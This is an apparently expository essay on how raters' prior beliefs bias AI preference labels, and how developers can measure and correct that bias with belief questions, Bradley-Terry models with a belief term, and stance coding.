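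The result is suggestive but not conclusive. The analysis covered 138 people after attention checks and group balancing, and it used only the answers they were extremely confident about. The crash video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous without changing what they thought of this particular car.

Attitudes to AI can matter even when a task has a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Among those surveyed beforehand, people skeptical of AI caught more errors, and this attitude predicted performance better than demographics did.

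A rater can judge a finished answer to an ordinary factual question, so their expectations about what the AI will do next should matter little. Those expectations matter more when the assistant acts for the user. A rater comparing two plans for repairing a program may prefer a complete rewrite if they trust the assistant to finish it, and a small fix if they don't. A developer can ask raters once how often they expect the assistant to complete such tasks correctly. It can also tell them about known limitations or show them recent examples of the assistant's work, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend. The developer has a good reason to correct mistaken beliefs about its product, unlike mistaken beliefs about the minimum wage.

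### What the questions would cost

Community Alignment's size and pay make it a useful basis for a budget. Zhang and colleagues paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. If a belief question takes eight seconds, each answer costs between 6 and 20 cents in wages. The table applies these rates to several plans. The times are assumptions, as is the estimate that one comparison in fifty depends on a disputed claim.

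| Plan | Times asked | Rater hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-second question on every comparison | 233,319 | 518 | $14,500 to $46,700 |
| Eight-second question once per conversation | About 90,500 | 201 | $5,600 to $18,100 |
| Two-minute survey once per rater | 3,603 | 120 | $3,400 to $10,800 |
| Eight-second question on disputed comparisons | 4,666 | 10 | $290 to $930 |
| Twenty-second question on disputed comparisons | 4,666 | 26 | $730 to $2,300 |

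The number of conversations is estimated from the median rater, who completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. Asking raters about their prior belief once per conversation works only if the conversation stays on the same claim.

Asking only on disputed comparisons reduces the wages by 98%, and most of the answers lost concern prompts where there was no relevant belief to record. The developer has to find those comparisons first. Having a language model sort all 233,319 for one cent each would add about $2,300, which is more than the eight-second questions themselves would cost. The total of $2,600 to $3,300 would still be far below the cost of asking on every comparison.

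The saving could pay for a better question, one that gives raters twenty seconds to read a precise claim, choose a probability and consider answering "don't know". Adding the two-minute survey, with one ideology question and a few on important topics, would bring total wages to between $4,100 and $13,100. An analyst could use the survey answers when the sorting missed a disputed claim.

A separate survey can cost more than these figures suggest if raters don't return. Beck and colleagues paid 3,187 people £0.75 each to answer six questions about AI, then invited them to the main task a week later. Only 1,230 completed it. The survey therefore cost £1.94 for each rater who did both, almost as much as the £1.95 each earned for the task. Raters on a long contract are more likely to come back, but a developer should budget for some who leave. Beck and colleagues waited a week because asking raters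 about a belief may change how they label.

Raters' wages also don't cover the work of writing and translating the questions. When the developer supplies the prompts, staff can write and test a question for each disputed claim in advance. But Community Alignment's raters wrote every prompt after the first in a conversation, so nobody could know beforehand which claims would come up. A language model could draft a question while the rater waited, but its wording would be untested. For these prompts, a question about the general topic may be the most specific one that a developer can ask reliably.

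## When to ask: before or after judging

A developer has to decide when raters should answer a belief question. If they answer before reading the two responses, the question may remind them which side they are on and change how they label the responses. If they answer afterwards, the responses may have changed their belief. Political scientists face the same choice when they study how people with different views react to a message, and they have run experiments on both risks.

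### How timing can distort the belief effect

An earlier question can affect a later answer by bringing something to mind, which survey researchers call priming. In the running example, 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers prefer response A, the one that supports the claim. Suppose raters rely more on their belief when they have just stated it, and the shares become 85% and 35%. The belief effect rises from 40 points to 50. If three-quarters of the raters are believers, A's overall share also rises, from 70% to 72.5%. In the exact solution for DPO with β = 0.1, that increase multiplies the odds of A by a further 3.4. If the pool is evenly split, A's share stays at 60%, and nobody would notice the change from the overall result.

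Priming could also make the belief effect smaller. A rater who has just written down an opinion may try harder to be fair to the other side.

Asking raters about their beliefs after they judge keeps the question from influencing their labels, but judging can change the beliefs they report. Suppose 80 of 100 believers and 40 of 100 non-believers prefer response A, which supports the claim, and half of the raters who chose against their belief are persuaded by the response they chose. Ten of the 20 believers who preferred B now say they reject the claim, and 20 of the 40 non-believers who preferred A now say they accept it. The dataset then shows 110 believers, 100 of whom preferred A (91%), and 90 non-believers, 20 of whom preferred A (22%). The effect of belief appears to be 69 percentage points instead of 40, although the labels are the same.

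This error is called post-treatment bias because it comes from sorting people by something the treatment (here, reading the responses) may have changed. It can occur even when raters don't change their minds, since some will report whatever belief makes their label look reasonable. If beliefs change in ways unrelated to the rater's choice, the gap shrinks instead, as it does when raters answer unreliably.

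Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) explain in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* why no order of questions avoids both problems. An analyst of preference labels needs, from the same rater, a label that the belief question has not influenced and a belief that the responses have not influenced. The analyst would have to ask about the belief after the rater judges to get the first, and before the rater sees the responses to get the second.

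### Sorting people by a later answer

In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) showed how badly an answer given after judging can mislead researchers. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible pick for the US Supreme Court. Participants said how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, then placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

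The mention of Trump lowered support for Eid by 0.21 points on a four-point scale, which is unsurprising in a mostly Democratic sample. The researchers then split participants by how politically close they felt to her, as measured after they read the biography. The mention of Trump appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among those who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both estimates were highly significant but biased.

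The mention of Trump had led participants to place Eid about one point further to the right, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the group that read about Trump. The split therefore compared conservatives who had read about Trump with centrists who had not, and no longer isolated the effect of reading about him. Similarly, if raters report their beliefs after reading response A, the people recorded as believers will include some whom response A has just persuaded.

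Experts often make this kind of mistake. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 articles with experiments from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers had controlled for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have affected.

They also warn against the popular check of testing whether the treatment changed the average answer and carrying on if it did not. Suppose a dataset has 100 believers and 100 non-believers, and half of each group prefers A, so belief has no effect. If half of the raters who chose against their belief then change it to match their choice, 25 people switch in each direction. The groups stay the same size, but 75% of recorded believers now prefer A, compared with 25% of recorded non-believers. The check finds no problem because the average belief is unchanged, yet the data show a false belief effect of 50 percentage points.

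They advise researchers to collect such answers in an earlier survey or, if that is impossible, to ask before the experiment and keep the questions well separated from it. They acknowledge that asking first may prime people.

### How much an earlier question matters

Samara Klar, Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison argued the opposite in 2020, saying that asking people about an identity, such as party or race, can change how they react to what comes next, so measuring it first is not necessarily safe. Blackwell and colleagues note that researchers have documented priming by many kinds of question, with some effects lasting weeks.

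However, experiments that compare timings have mostly found small differences. Bethany Albertson and Stephen Jessee ran an experiment that described the same spending as either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and varied when people answered questions about racial resentment. The timing made little difference to how strongly resentment predicted people's reaction to the wording. In several experiments, Geoffrey Sheagley and Scott Clifford got similar results whether they asked just before the experiment or in an earlier survey. *Where to place sensitive questions* (2025) reports that measures of prejudice also gave similar results wherever they were placed, and suggests that asking first may be best.

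A harder test is to ask people the same question before and after the treatment, since they may try to keep their answers consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston did this in 2021 and found no significant change in the results of six experiments. Researchers adopted the design quickly because it saves money. Detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) takes about 1,000 people if they answer only afterwards, but between 200 and 600 if they answer twice.

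In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested whether asking people beforehand changes the measured effect of an experiment. Each of 13,163 Americans took part in six experiments, answering only afterwards in two chosen at random and both before and after in the other four. Answering twice made the effects 20% smaller on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In one experiment, for example, people learned that foreign aid is only about 1% of the federal budget. Among participants from Prolific, an online study recruitment platform, this raised support for aid by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale if they answered only afterwards and by 6.8 points if they had also answered before.

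This 20% should not be subtracted from a belief effect. One explanation Jordan and colleagues consider is that people stick to what they have already said, so new information moves them less. A rater who sticks to a stated belief would give less weight to a response's quality and more to its stance, which would make the belief effect larger. The pressure to be consistent may also be weaker for raters, because judging which response is better is different from judging whether a claim is true.

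The direction of the effect is not settled even in surveys. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* describes two experiments in which answering repeatedly let people revise their views, and the effects were larger.

Putting other questions between the belief question and the responses may do little to weaken priming. When Jordan and colleagues varied the amount of material between the two answers, each additional item was associated with a further reduction of about 1% in the effect, which they regard as close to negligible. They tested separation only within a single survey, so a gap of several days might still make a difference.

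### Weighing the two biases

Either timing can bias the results, so it helps to know how much of each bias would overturn a result. Blackwell and colleagues calculated this for survey experiments, and their reasoning also applies to labels. Suppose that answering a belief question first changes the labels of at most 5% of believers and 5% of non-believers. Each group's share choosing A is then within 5 points of what it would have been, so if the measured belief effect is 40 points, the true effect could be between 30 and 50. Priming could account for all 40 points only if it changed the labels of at least 20% of raters.

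When raters state their beliefs after judging, the size of the error depends on how evenly they split between believers and non-believers. Suppose there are 900 believers and 100 non-believers, and again 80% and 40% prefer A. If 50 of the believers who preferred B now say they reject the claim, they make up a third of the recorded non-believers. The belief effect then appears to be 58 points instead of 40, although only 5% of raters changed their stated belief. If asking beforehand primed 5% of the raters in each group, the result could move by at most 10 points.

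Blackwell and colleagues applied their method to an experiment that Jeremy Horowitz and Kathleen Klaus ran in Kenya's Rift Valley. Participants heard a candidate's speech with or without a passage about land. Horowitz and Klaus tested whether the passage increased support more among people who felt insecure about their land rights, and they randomised whether they asked participants about this insecurity before or after the speech. The simple estimates suggested that the passage's effect on support was 25 to 50 percentage points larger among insecure participants.

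For participants who answered afterwards, that difference could disappear if the timing had changed 7% of their answers about land rights. For those who answered first, it could disappear with priming of about 20%. This comparison makes asking first look better than it should, because the 20% figure assumes that priming can push support for the candidate in only one direction. Without that assumption, the figure would be about 10%. Both estimates were also imprecise, so they can't show which order other projects should use. Still, they are consistent with the arithmetic above, which favours asking first when few raters hold one of the beliefs.

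### From survey participants to paid raters

Raters who answer a question about their views on gun control and then compare two responses about it may guess that someone is checking them for bias. If they then pick the response they disagree with in order to look fair, the label is worse than if nobody had asked about their views. Researchers call this a demand effect, in which participants work out what a study is for and change their behavior to suit it.

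In 2019, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested for demand effects by repeating five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some participants what the researchers expected to find did not change the results. Even offering people money to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently produce the expected answers. This suggests that people who only guess the hypothesis are also unlikely to act on it.

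This is less reassuring about paid raters, whose job includes trying to please the client. A survey participant gains nothing by guessing correctly, but raters work from long written instructions about what the client wants and may lose the contract if their labels look wrong.

Raters also judge many more items than survey participants do, and may make hundreds of comparisons on a long contract. If two pairs concern the same claim, asking for the rater's opinion after the first pair means asking before the second, so only the first label is free of priming. Raters will also come to expect the question, and by the tenth pair they may be thinking about their own opinion while reading, even if the question always comes after the judgment.

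Repetition might instead make the question so routine that raters stop noticing it, but surveys provide little evidence for this. Jordan and colleagues found a similar reduction in effects among people who had taken many surveys in the past month and those who had taken few. But answering many different surveys differs from answering one kind of question hundreds of times. These experiments also measured opinions on policies and politicians, not choices between two AI responses. The finding that priming is usually small is a reasonable starting assumption for preference labels, but a developer should check it before relying on it.

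### Asking raters to reflect on themselves

In *"Label from Somewhere"*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested "reflexive annotating", in which raters examine how their background affects their judgments while they make them. They regard a rater's point of view as useful knowledge that ordinary labels hide, so they were not trying to avoid priming.

The study's 30 raters, recruited through Prolific, first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability or disability, and noted how each had helped or harmed them. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. Finally, they reread the advertisements, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with a part of their identity and explained the connection. The researchers interviewed five of the raters afterwards.

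Some raters changed their minds. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed on reflection that asking for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak the language perfectly. Others became more aware of what they did not know, such as what it is like to live with a disability.

Other raters found the exercise upsetting or did as little as they could. One felt guilty about having had more opportunities because they were white, and another recalled painful childhood memories. One wrote only "Women" as an explanation. Some tags were also inaccurate. A rater who objected that the skincare advertisement excluded people on low incomes tagged the passage with gender.

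Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that read the texts twice without reflecting, so some raters might have spotted the language requirement without thinking about their identity. The study shows that raters can revise a judgment during this kind of reflection, but not how often the reflection causes the revision. The exercise is also a far stronger prompt than one question about the minimum wage. Raters spent 32 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to £4.80 for two texts. A brief belief question would probably have a much weaker effect, so a developer that wants ordinary labels should keep the question brief. Asking raters to explain how their identity affects their judgment is better suited to a small separate study.

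### Four times to ask

Asking raters about their beliefs in a separate session, several days before they judge the responses, comes closest to avoiding both biases. The responses can't influence an answer given days earlier, and most raters will have stopped thinking about the question by the time they start labeling. The developer can also mix the disputed claims with unrelated ones so that raters are less likely to guess the purpose. The main drawback is that many raters may not come back, as happened to Beck and colleagues. The developer also has to know the claims in advance, and beliefs about current events may change between sessions.

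A recruitment platform may already have a rater's answers about politics or religion in a stored profile. Using these answers takes none of the rater's time and doesn't remind raters of their beliefs during the task. But the profiles contain general facts such as party affiliation, not beliefs about specific claims. The answers may also be years old, so the developer should ask the platform for the date of each one. Profiles are most useful for recruiting a politically balanced pool and for providing some information about raters who skip the belief question.

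Asking just before each disputed pair records the rater's current belief about the exact claim. It works for one-off tasks where raters won't return, and for conversations whose claims nobody could have predicted. It also carries the greatest risk of priming. PARETO's participants stated their position on an issue shortly before reading a response about it, which may have primed them to favour their own side's responses more. If the developer knows the claims in advance, raters can answer all the belief questions at the start of a session and then label pairs on other subjects first. This makes the connection between the questions and the disputed pairs less obvious, though the evidence on spacing suggests that it won't reduce priming much.

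Asking about a rater's beliefs after they give a label doesn't affect that label, which will appeal to developers who care more about the labels than about the beliefs. This order is reasonable for traits that reading two AI responses is unlikely to change, such as a rater's religion. It still carries some risk, since Montgomery and colleagues cite research in which treatments changed how people reported their race or party. The responses can too easily affect raters' answers about the disputed claim itself, so a developer should not estimate a belief effect from those answers alone.

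A developer with raters on long contracts should therefore ask about their beliefs in an earlier session, because most of them will be available again. For one-off tasks, asking just before the disputed pairs is usually the better compromise. Asking then may change the labels slightly, but the developer knows that the raters held their beliefs before judging.

### A test of timing

Any project can measure how much timing matters for its own raters by randomly assigning some to answer the belief question before each pair of responses and others to answer it afterwards. Both groups judge the same pairs, in which the two responses take opposite sides of a disputed claim. Each rater should keep the same timing throughout and see only one pair per claim, so that a question asked after one pair does not affect how the rater judges the next.

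| What to compare between the groups | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Share of raters who prefer A, pair by pair | Answering first changed the labels |
| Average reported belief, claim by claim | Reading the responses changed the reported beliefs |
| Belief effect | Either of these, or both |

The first two comparisons can both miss a problem. When raters are split evenly between believers and non-believers, priming can push believers toward A and non-believers toward B without changing A's overall share. Reported beliefs can also shift in both directions without changing the average. To address this, the developer can survey everyone a week before the test and sort both groups by those answers. Both groups give those answers before reading anything, so if the belief effect still differs between the groups, the cause is the question that one group answered just before labeling.

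For claims that split raters evenly, the test needs about 2,400 labels, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the belief effect from 40 points to 50. It needs more if each rater supplies many of the labels, because one person's choices tend to be similar. The project would have bought most of these labels anyway, so the extra cost is mainly the belief questions and the earlier survey.

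A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that timing is harmless. Before the test, the developer should decide how large a difference it could tolerate, such as 5 points, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly four times as many labels as detecting a 10-point difference.

If answering first changes the labels, the developer should move the belief questions to an earlier session and train the assistant on labels from the group that answered afterwards. If the labels match but the belief effect is larger among raters who answered afterwards, the responses have probably influenced the beliefs they reported, and the developer should analyze only the answers given beforehand. If the differences are all within the limit, the developer can ask the belief questions just before each disputed pair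 and save the cost of a separate session.

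## Estimating the belief effect

A developer that recorded raters' beliefs before they judged the responses can compare believers' labels with everyone else's. In the running example, 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers prefer response A, a difference of 40 percentage points. But that difference depends on the quality of the responses as well as on how strongly beliefs sway raters. If A were so well written that 99% of believers chose it, and beliefs swayed raters just as strongly, 94% of non-believers would choose it too, a difference of only 5 points. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, the difference is the same in both cases, so that scale is better for comparing the effect of beliefs across pairs of responses.

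### Adding belief to the Bradley-Terry model

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out what the standard model assumes about people. Each rater adds a personal bias to the quality of each response and picks the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if those biases are independent of one another and have a particular distribution, called the Gumbel. Raters who share a belief break this assumption, because their biases push in the same direction. Adding a term for belief takes out the shared part:

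ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = Δq + γ × b × Δs

- Δq is the quality gap, q(A) − q(B). It covers everything about the two responses that appeals to raters whatever they believe.
- b is the rater's prior belief, from −1 (certain that the claim is false) through 0 (undecided) to +1 (certain that it is true).
- Δs is the difference in stance, s(A) − s(B), where s is 1 for a response that supports the claim, 0 for one that disputes it and 0.5 for one that gives both sides.
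- γ (gamma) is the belief effect on the log-odds scale.

In the running example A supports the claim and B disputes it, so Δs is 1. If believers have b = +1 and non-believers b = −1, the two shares give two equations:

Δq + γ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

Δq − γ = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405

Half the sum of the two log-odds is the quality gap, 0.490, and half their difference is γ, 0.896. A neutral rater has b = 0, so the quality gap alone gives a 62% chance of preferring A. In a pool that is three-quarters believers, raters prefer A 70% of the time, an apparent gap of 0.847. A reward model fitted to those labels without the beliefs would therefore overestimate A's advantage by 73%.

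The 62% figure assumes that every non-believer is certain the claim is false. If the non-believers were merely undecided (b = 0), the same labels would give a quality gap of −0.405 and a γ of 1.792, and a neutral rater would prefer A 40% of the time. A yes-or-no question about belief can't distinguish these cases, but the developer can instead ask for a probability from 0 to 100, then subtract 50 and divide by 50 to get b. This assumes that a step from 50 to 75 affects preferences as much as a step from 75 to 100, which a developer with enough labels can test by estimating a separate effect for each band of answers.

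Placing a balanced response halfway between the two sides is also an assumption, but PARETO's approval scores support it. Conservatives approved of the conservative response 0.06 more than the balanced one, and liberals approved of the conservative response 0.21 less than the balanced one, so the gap between the two sides was 0.27. When the conservative response was compared with the liberal one instead, the gap was 0.54, twice as large. Δq includes both sides' general preference for balance.

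### What the data must contain

If every rater believes the claim, the developer sees only the 80% preference for A. That fixes the sum of Δq and γ at 1.386 but not how it divides between them. The preference could come entirely from A's quality, entirely from the raters' beliefs, or from both. Collecting more labels from the same people only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. The belief effect also disappears from the formula when both responses take the same side, because Δs is then zero. So γ is identified only if raters with different beliefs judge pairs whose responses differ in stance.

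*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) proves that a Bradley-Terry model with added variables is identified when none of those variables can be rebuilt from the quality scores and the other variables. As *Recent advances in the Bradley-Terry Model* (2026) explains, anything fixed about an item can be absorbed into its score. A response's stance is fixed, but belief multiplied by stance changes from rater to rater. The developer can therefore estimate how differently believers and non-believers react to a stance, but can't separate quality from a liking for that stance that both groups share. Ferrara and colleagues proved this limit for labels alone.

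In a dataset with one rater per prompt, such as PRISM, believers and non-believers judge different pairs, which may also differ in quality. Chance can also give the groups different kinds of items. In one hate speech dataset, *Who and What?* found an apparent link between being Hindu and reacting differently to slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. The posts with many of these happened to have gone to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

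Assigning prompts at random prevents this, but the developer would still underestimate γ with only one label per pair. When one response is much better than the other, nearly all raters prefer it, so their beliefs have little effect. The developer can't identify these pairs from a single label each. If quality gaps varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.5, the developer would estimate a true γ of 0.90 as about 0.67.

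Knowledge is harder to control for because it is often correlated with belief. Suppose beliefs have no influence and 90% of well-informed raters prefer A because it is more accurate, compared with 30% of other raters. If five in six believers are well informed but only one in six non-believers are, then 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers prefer A, as in the running example. A short quiz on the subject would reveal the cause. Among the well informed, believers and non-believers would both choose A 90% of the time, and γ would fall to zero. On settled facts, a quiz may not help much, because believing a true claim is part of being informed about it.

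There is evidence that truth explains some of the apparent reward for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each response agreed with them, in data from hh-rlhf, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

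| Dataset | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 10.6 | 14.7 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 3.3 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf and Community Alignment, the advantage of agreeing with the user shrank or reversed when the user was wrong. In Chatbot Arena it grew, so a preference for true answers can't fully explain the votes there. It may have grown because the voters were judging answers to their own questions. None of the three datasets contains raters' beliefs about the claims, so we can't estimate γ from these margins.

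### How many labels it takes

The uncertainty in γ for a single pair depends on how many raters there are on each side. With n₁ believers, of whom a share p₁ prefer A, and n₀ non-believers with share p₀, the standard error is approximately

½ √[ 1/(n₁p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n₀p₀(1 − p₀)) ]

| Believers | Non-believers | Standard error of γ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.34 |
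| 5 | 5 | 0.72 |

With 100 raters on each side, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from 0.58 to 1.21. The quality gap has the same standard error, so the 95% interval for the neutral rater's 62% runs from 54% to 69%. A moderately uneven split between the sides reduces precision only slightly, but a very uneven one wastes raters because the smaller group limits precision. With only ten raters in total, the standard error is nearly as large as the effect.

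Few developers will pay for 200 raters on every disputed pair, but they can pool many pairs instead. With ten raters on each of 200 pairs, or 2,000 labels in total, the average γ across pairs has a standard error of about 0.05. Each pair still needs its own quality gap, and estimating all of those gaps freely can inflate γ when there are few raters per pair. In the extreme case of one believer and one non-believer per pair, the standard fitting method gives a γ twice the true value.

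A multilevel model avoids this by treating the quality gaps as draws from a common distribution and estimating how spread out they are. It can do the same for γ, which will differ between claims. Suppose the true effects average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the labels from one pair's ten raters give an estimate of 2.0. The model gives that estimate a weight of 15% and the average a weight of 85%, which produces a new estimate of 1.06. The typical error for a pair falls from 0.72 to 0.28. With 100 raters a side, the pair's own labels would get 78% of the weight.

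The model also needs a level for raters, because many labels from one person are not independent evidence about everyone who shares that person's belief. *Who and What?* demonstrates this with offensiveness ratings by 262 people. In a regression that allowed for differences between comments but not between raters, people in their late twenties gave ratings 0.30 points lower than the oldest group, with a p-value below one in a billion. When the researchers also allowed each rater a personal baseline, the estimate was still 0.30, but its standard error was about 3.5 times as large and the difference was no longer significant. Every other demographic effect that had been significant also lost significance.

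A model of preference labels needs more than a baseline for each rater, because a rater's leniency cancels out when they compare two responses. Raters who give the same answer to the belief question can still differ in how much a response's stance sways them, so the model needs a separate stance effect for each rater, drawn from a common distribution. The number of raters then limits precision more than the number of labels does. Ali and colleagues used a model with baselines for both raters and responses. They had an average of 3.1 raters per response and five responses per rater, which is enough data to estimate an average difference between liberals and conservatives but far too little to identify which responses divided them.

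These rater-level terms are meant to make the uncertainty estimates accurate, and a developer shouldn't read them as profiles of individuals. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) re-analysed PRISM and found lasting differences between people in how much they rewarded features such as length. But separate estimates of each person's tastes from two halves of that person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average. Participants had a median of six conversations, which was too few to measure any one person's tastes.

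### Coding the stance of each response

A developer that commissions one response for each side of a claim already knows the stances and only has to check that the writers followed instructions. For existing pairs, someone has to read the responses and label the stance of each.

People can code an AI response's stance on an issue very consistently when the categories are clear. For *IssueBench* (2025), two people coded 500 responses on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative, with an extra category for refusals, and disagreed on 14. The best of 13 language models scored 0.77 out of 1 on the same task, and 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" with "mostly". The model almost never mistook one side for the other. Human coders agreed less in *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), where Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68. An off-the-shelf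 classifier did badly in that study until the researchers trained it on 1,320 coded answers.

AI coders seem to struggle more when the text is informal or the question is vague. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had an AI judge decide whether generated replies to politicians' posts supported or opposed them. It classified 31 of 35 direct replies correctly, and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. With so few comments, its true accuracy on them could be anywhere from 64% to 90%. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three AI judges placed 100 responses on a left-right scale, and their average scores correlated at 0.63 with three people's average scores. The researchers had deliberately chosen the kind of response on which the AI judges disagreed most.

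For a preference dataset, the coder can compare the two responses and record which is more favourable to the specific claim, or that neither is. This is simpler than a left-right score and better suited to the dataset. It gives the difference used in the formula, and the coder doesn't have to decide whether a hedged response counts as "mostly" or "only" positive.

Random coding errors make γ too small. If the coder reverses the two stances in one pair out of ten, the average γ falls from 0.90 to about 0.72. But an AI coder's errors may not be random. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models that classified political texts. On elections, all four placed texts too far right more often than too far left. On race, three of the four did the opposite.

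Errors that follow a pattern can even make the estimate of γ too large. If half the pairs in a dataset differ bluntly in stance, with a γ of 1.2, and half differ subtly, with a γ of 0.4, the true average is 0.8. A developer whose coder recognised every blunt pair but only half of the subtle ones would estimate an average of 0.93. Egami and Shin (2026) warn in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that regressions can be substantially wrong even when an AI coder is more than 90% accurate.

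The usual remedy is to have people code a random sample of the pairs as well. In a simple version, the developer estimates γ from the AI's codes for the whole dataset and gets, say, 0.70. On the hand-coded sample, the AI's codes give 0.68 and the people's codes give 0.86, so the AI's errors lower the estimate by about 0.18. The developer adds that to 0.70 and gets 0.88. Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea more efficiently. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), it remains valid however biased the AI is, provided the researchers know each item's chance of getting a human code and that chance is never close to zero. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the typical sample as 5% to 10% of the texts, coded by experts. That would be 233 to 467 of the 4,666 disputed comparisons estimated for the budget above.

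Another method uses a table of how often the coder confuses each category with each other one to estimate the true proportions. A separate paper also called *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) did this for Reddit comments about the Israel-Gaza war, where the AI's labels matched a human coder's 87% of the time. The method assumes that the error rates stay the same. That is doubtful if the coder labels new topics after the check, so a developer would need a fresh sample for each new batch of claims.

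Egami and Shin propose a method that needs no human codes and instead uses three or more imperfect coders, such as models from different companies. It estimates each coder's error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. The method assumes that the coders' mistakes are independent of one another once the true stance and the features of the text are taken into account. Language models may well share misreadings that those features don't capture, so hand-coding a few hundred pairs seems the safer choice at this scale. With either method, developers should save the AI coder's probabilities along with its final answers, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using them can make the corrected estimates more precise.

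### Misreported beliefs

Raters who misreport their belief also shrink the estimate. With equal numbers of believers and non-believers, an error rate of one in ten narrows the gap from 40 points to 32 and lowers γ from 0.90 to 0.70. If one in five misreports, γ falls to 0.51. The neutral rater's share hardly changes, at 61% for both error rates.

Misreporting biases the estimate more when the pool is uneven. If there are 300 believers and 100 non-believers, and one in ten of each group again misreports, the dataset shows 280 believers, 79% of whom prefer A, and 120 non-believers, 50% of whom do. The estimated γ is 0.65, and the neutral rater's share rises from 62% to 66% because some of the belief effect is counted as part of the quality gap. Raters' beliefs had raised the share from 62% to 70%, so a developer using these figures would believe it had removed their influence when about half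 of it remained.

Asking some raters the belief question twice lets a developer estimate how often the answers are wrong. If each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time, so the developer can infer the error rate from the rate of disagreement. If the groups are the same size, the developer can then divide the observed 32-point gap by 0.8 to get the true gap of 40 points. The same correction works when a company adds random errors on purpose to protect raters' privacy, and the company then knows the error rate exactly. Repeating the question won't catch a rater who hides an unpopular opinion both times.

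These calculations describe what happens on average. Chen and colleagues note that in a single dataset, an estimate affected by such errors can be further from zero than the true value. A developer shouldn't assume that its estimate of γ is a safe minimum just because some raters misreported.

### Causes that can pass for belief

Raters respond to much besides stance. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of the responses in PRISM and found that length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, after they controlled for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Responses with lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher, and those with language typical of refusals scored 2.1 points lower.

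A preference for longer answers that all raters share does not distort γ, because it is part of the quality gap. γ is distorted when believers and non-believers value length differently and length is correlated with stance. For example, if believers prefer longer answers and the responses supporting the claim tend to be longer, γ will include some of that preference. PRISM suggests that this is a realistic worry. Its participants varied considerably in how much they rewarded length, and those who cared more that an AI should reflect their values rewarded it less. Length also mattered more in conversations about controversial topics. The best protection is to write the two responses to the same length. For existing pairs, the developer can add a term for belief multiplied by the difference in length, so that the model estimates both influences from the same labels.

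Position on the screen is easier to handle. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) adds one coefficient to the Bradley-Terry model for the advantage of a position. Letting this coefficient vary by feature changed the typical score by only 1% of the spread in scores. When estimating the belief effect, the developer should also randomise which response comes first, so that neither stance gets the better position more often.

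After adding such controls, the developer can convert γ into percentage points. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this for response features by switching a feature from one value to the other, holding length constant, and averaging the change in the predicted chance of winning. The developer could switch each rater's belief from −1 to +1 in the same way.

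No regression can control for every relevant feature, so researchers at Anthropic estimated how an unmeasured one might affect their results by leaving out one measured feature at a time and refitting the regression. Individual estimates changed, but the overall pattern held. Agreement with stated views and agreement with implied views were too closely related to separate, so the researchers reported a combined effect. A developer that includes ideology, party and belief about the claim in one regression may have the same problem.

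The rater's condition during a shift could matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that long exposure to distressing material might lead raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation, and they describe how to audit for this effect. Most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels.

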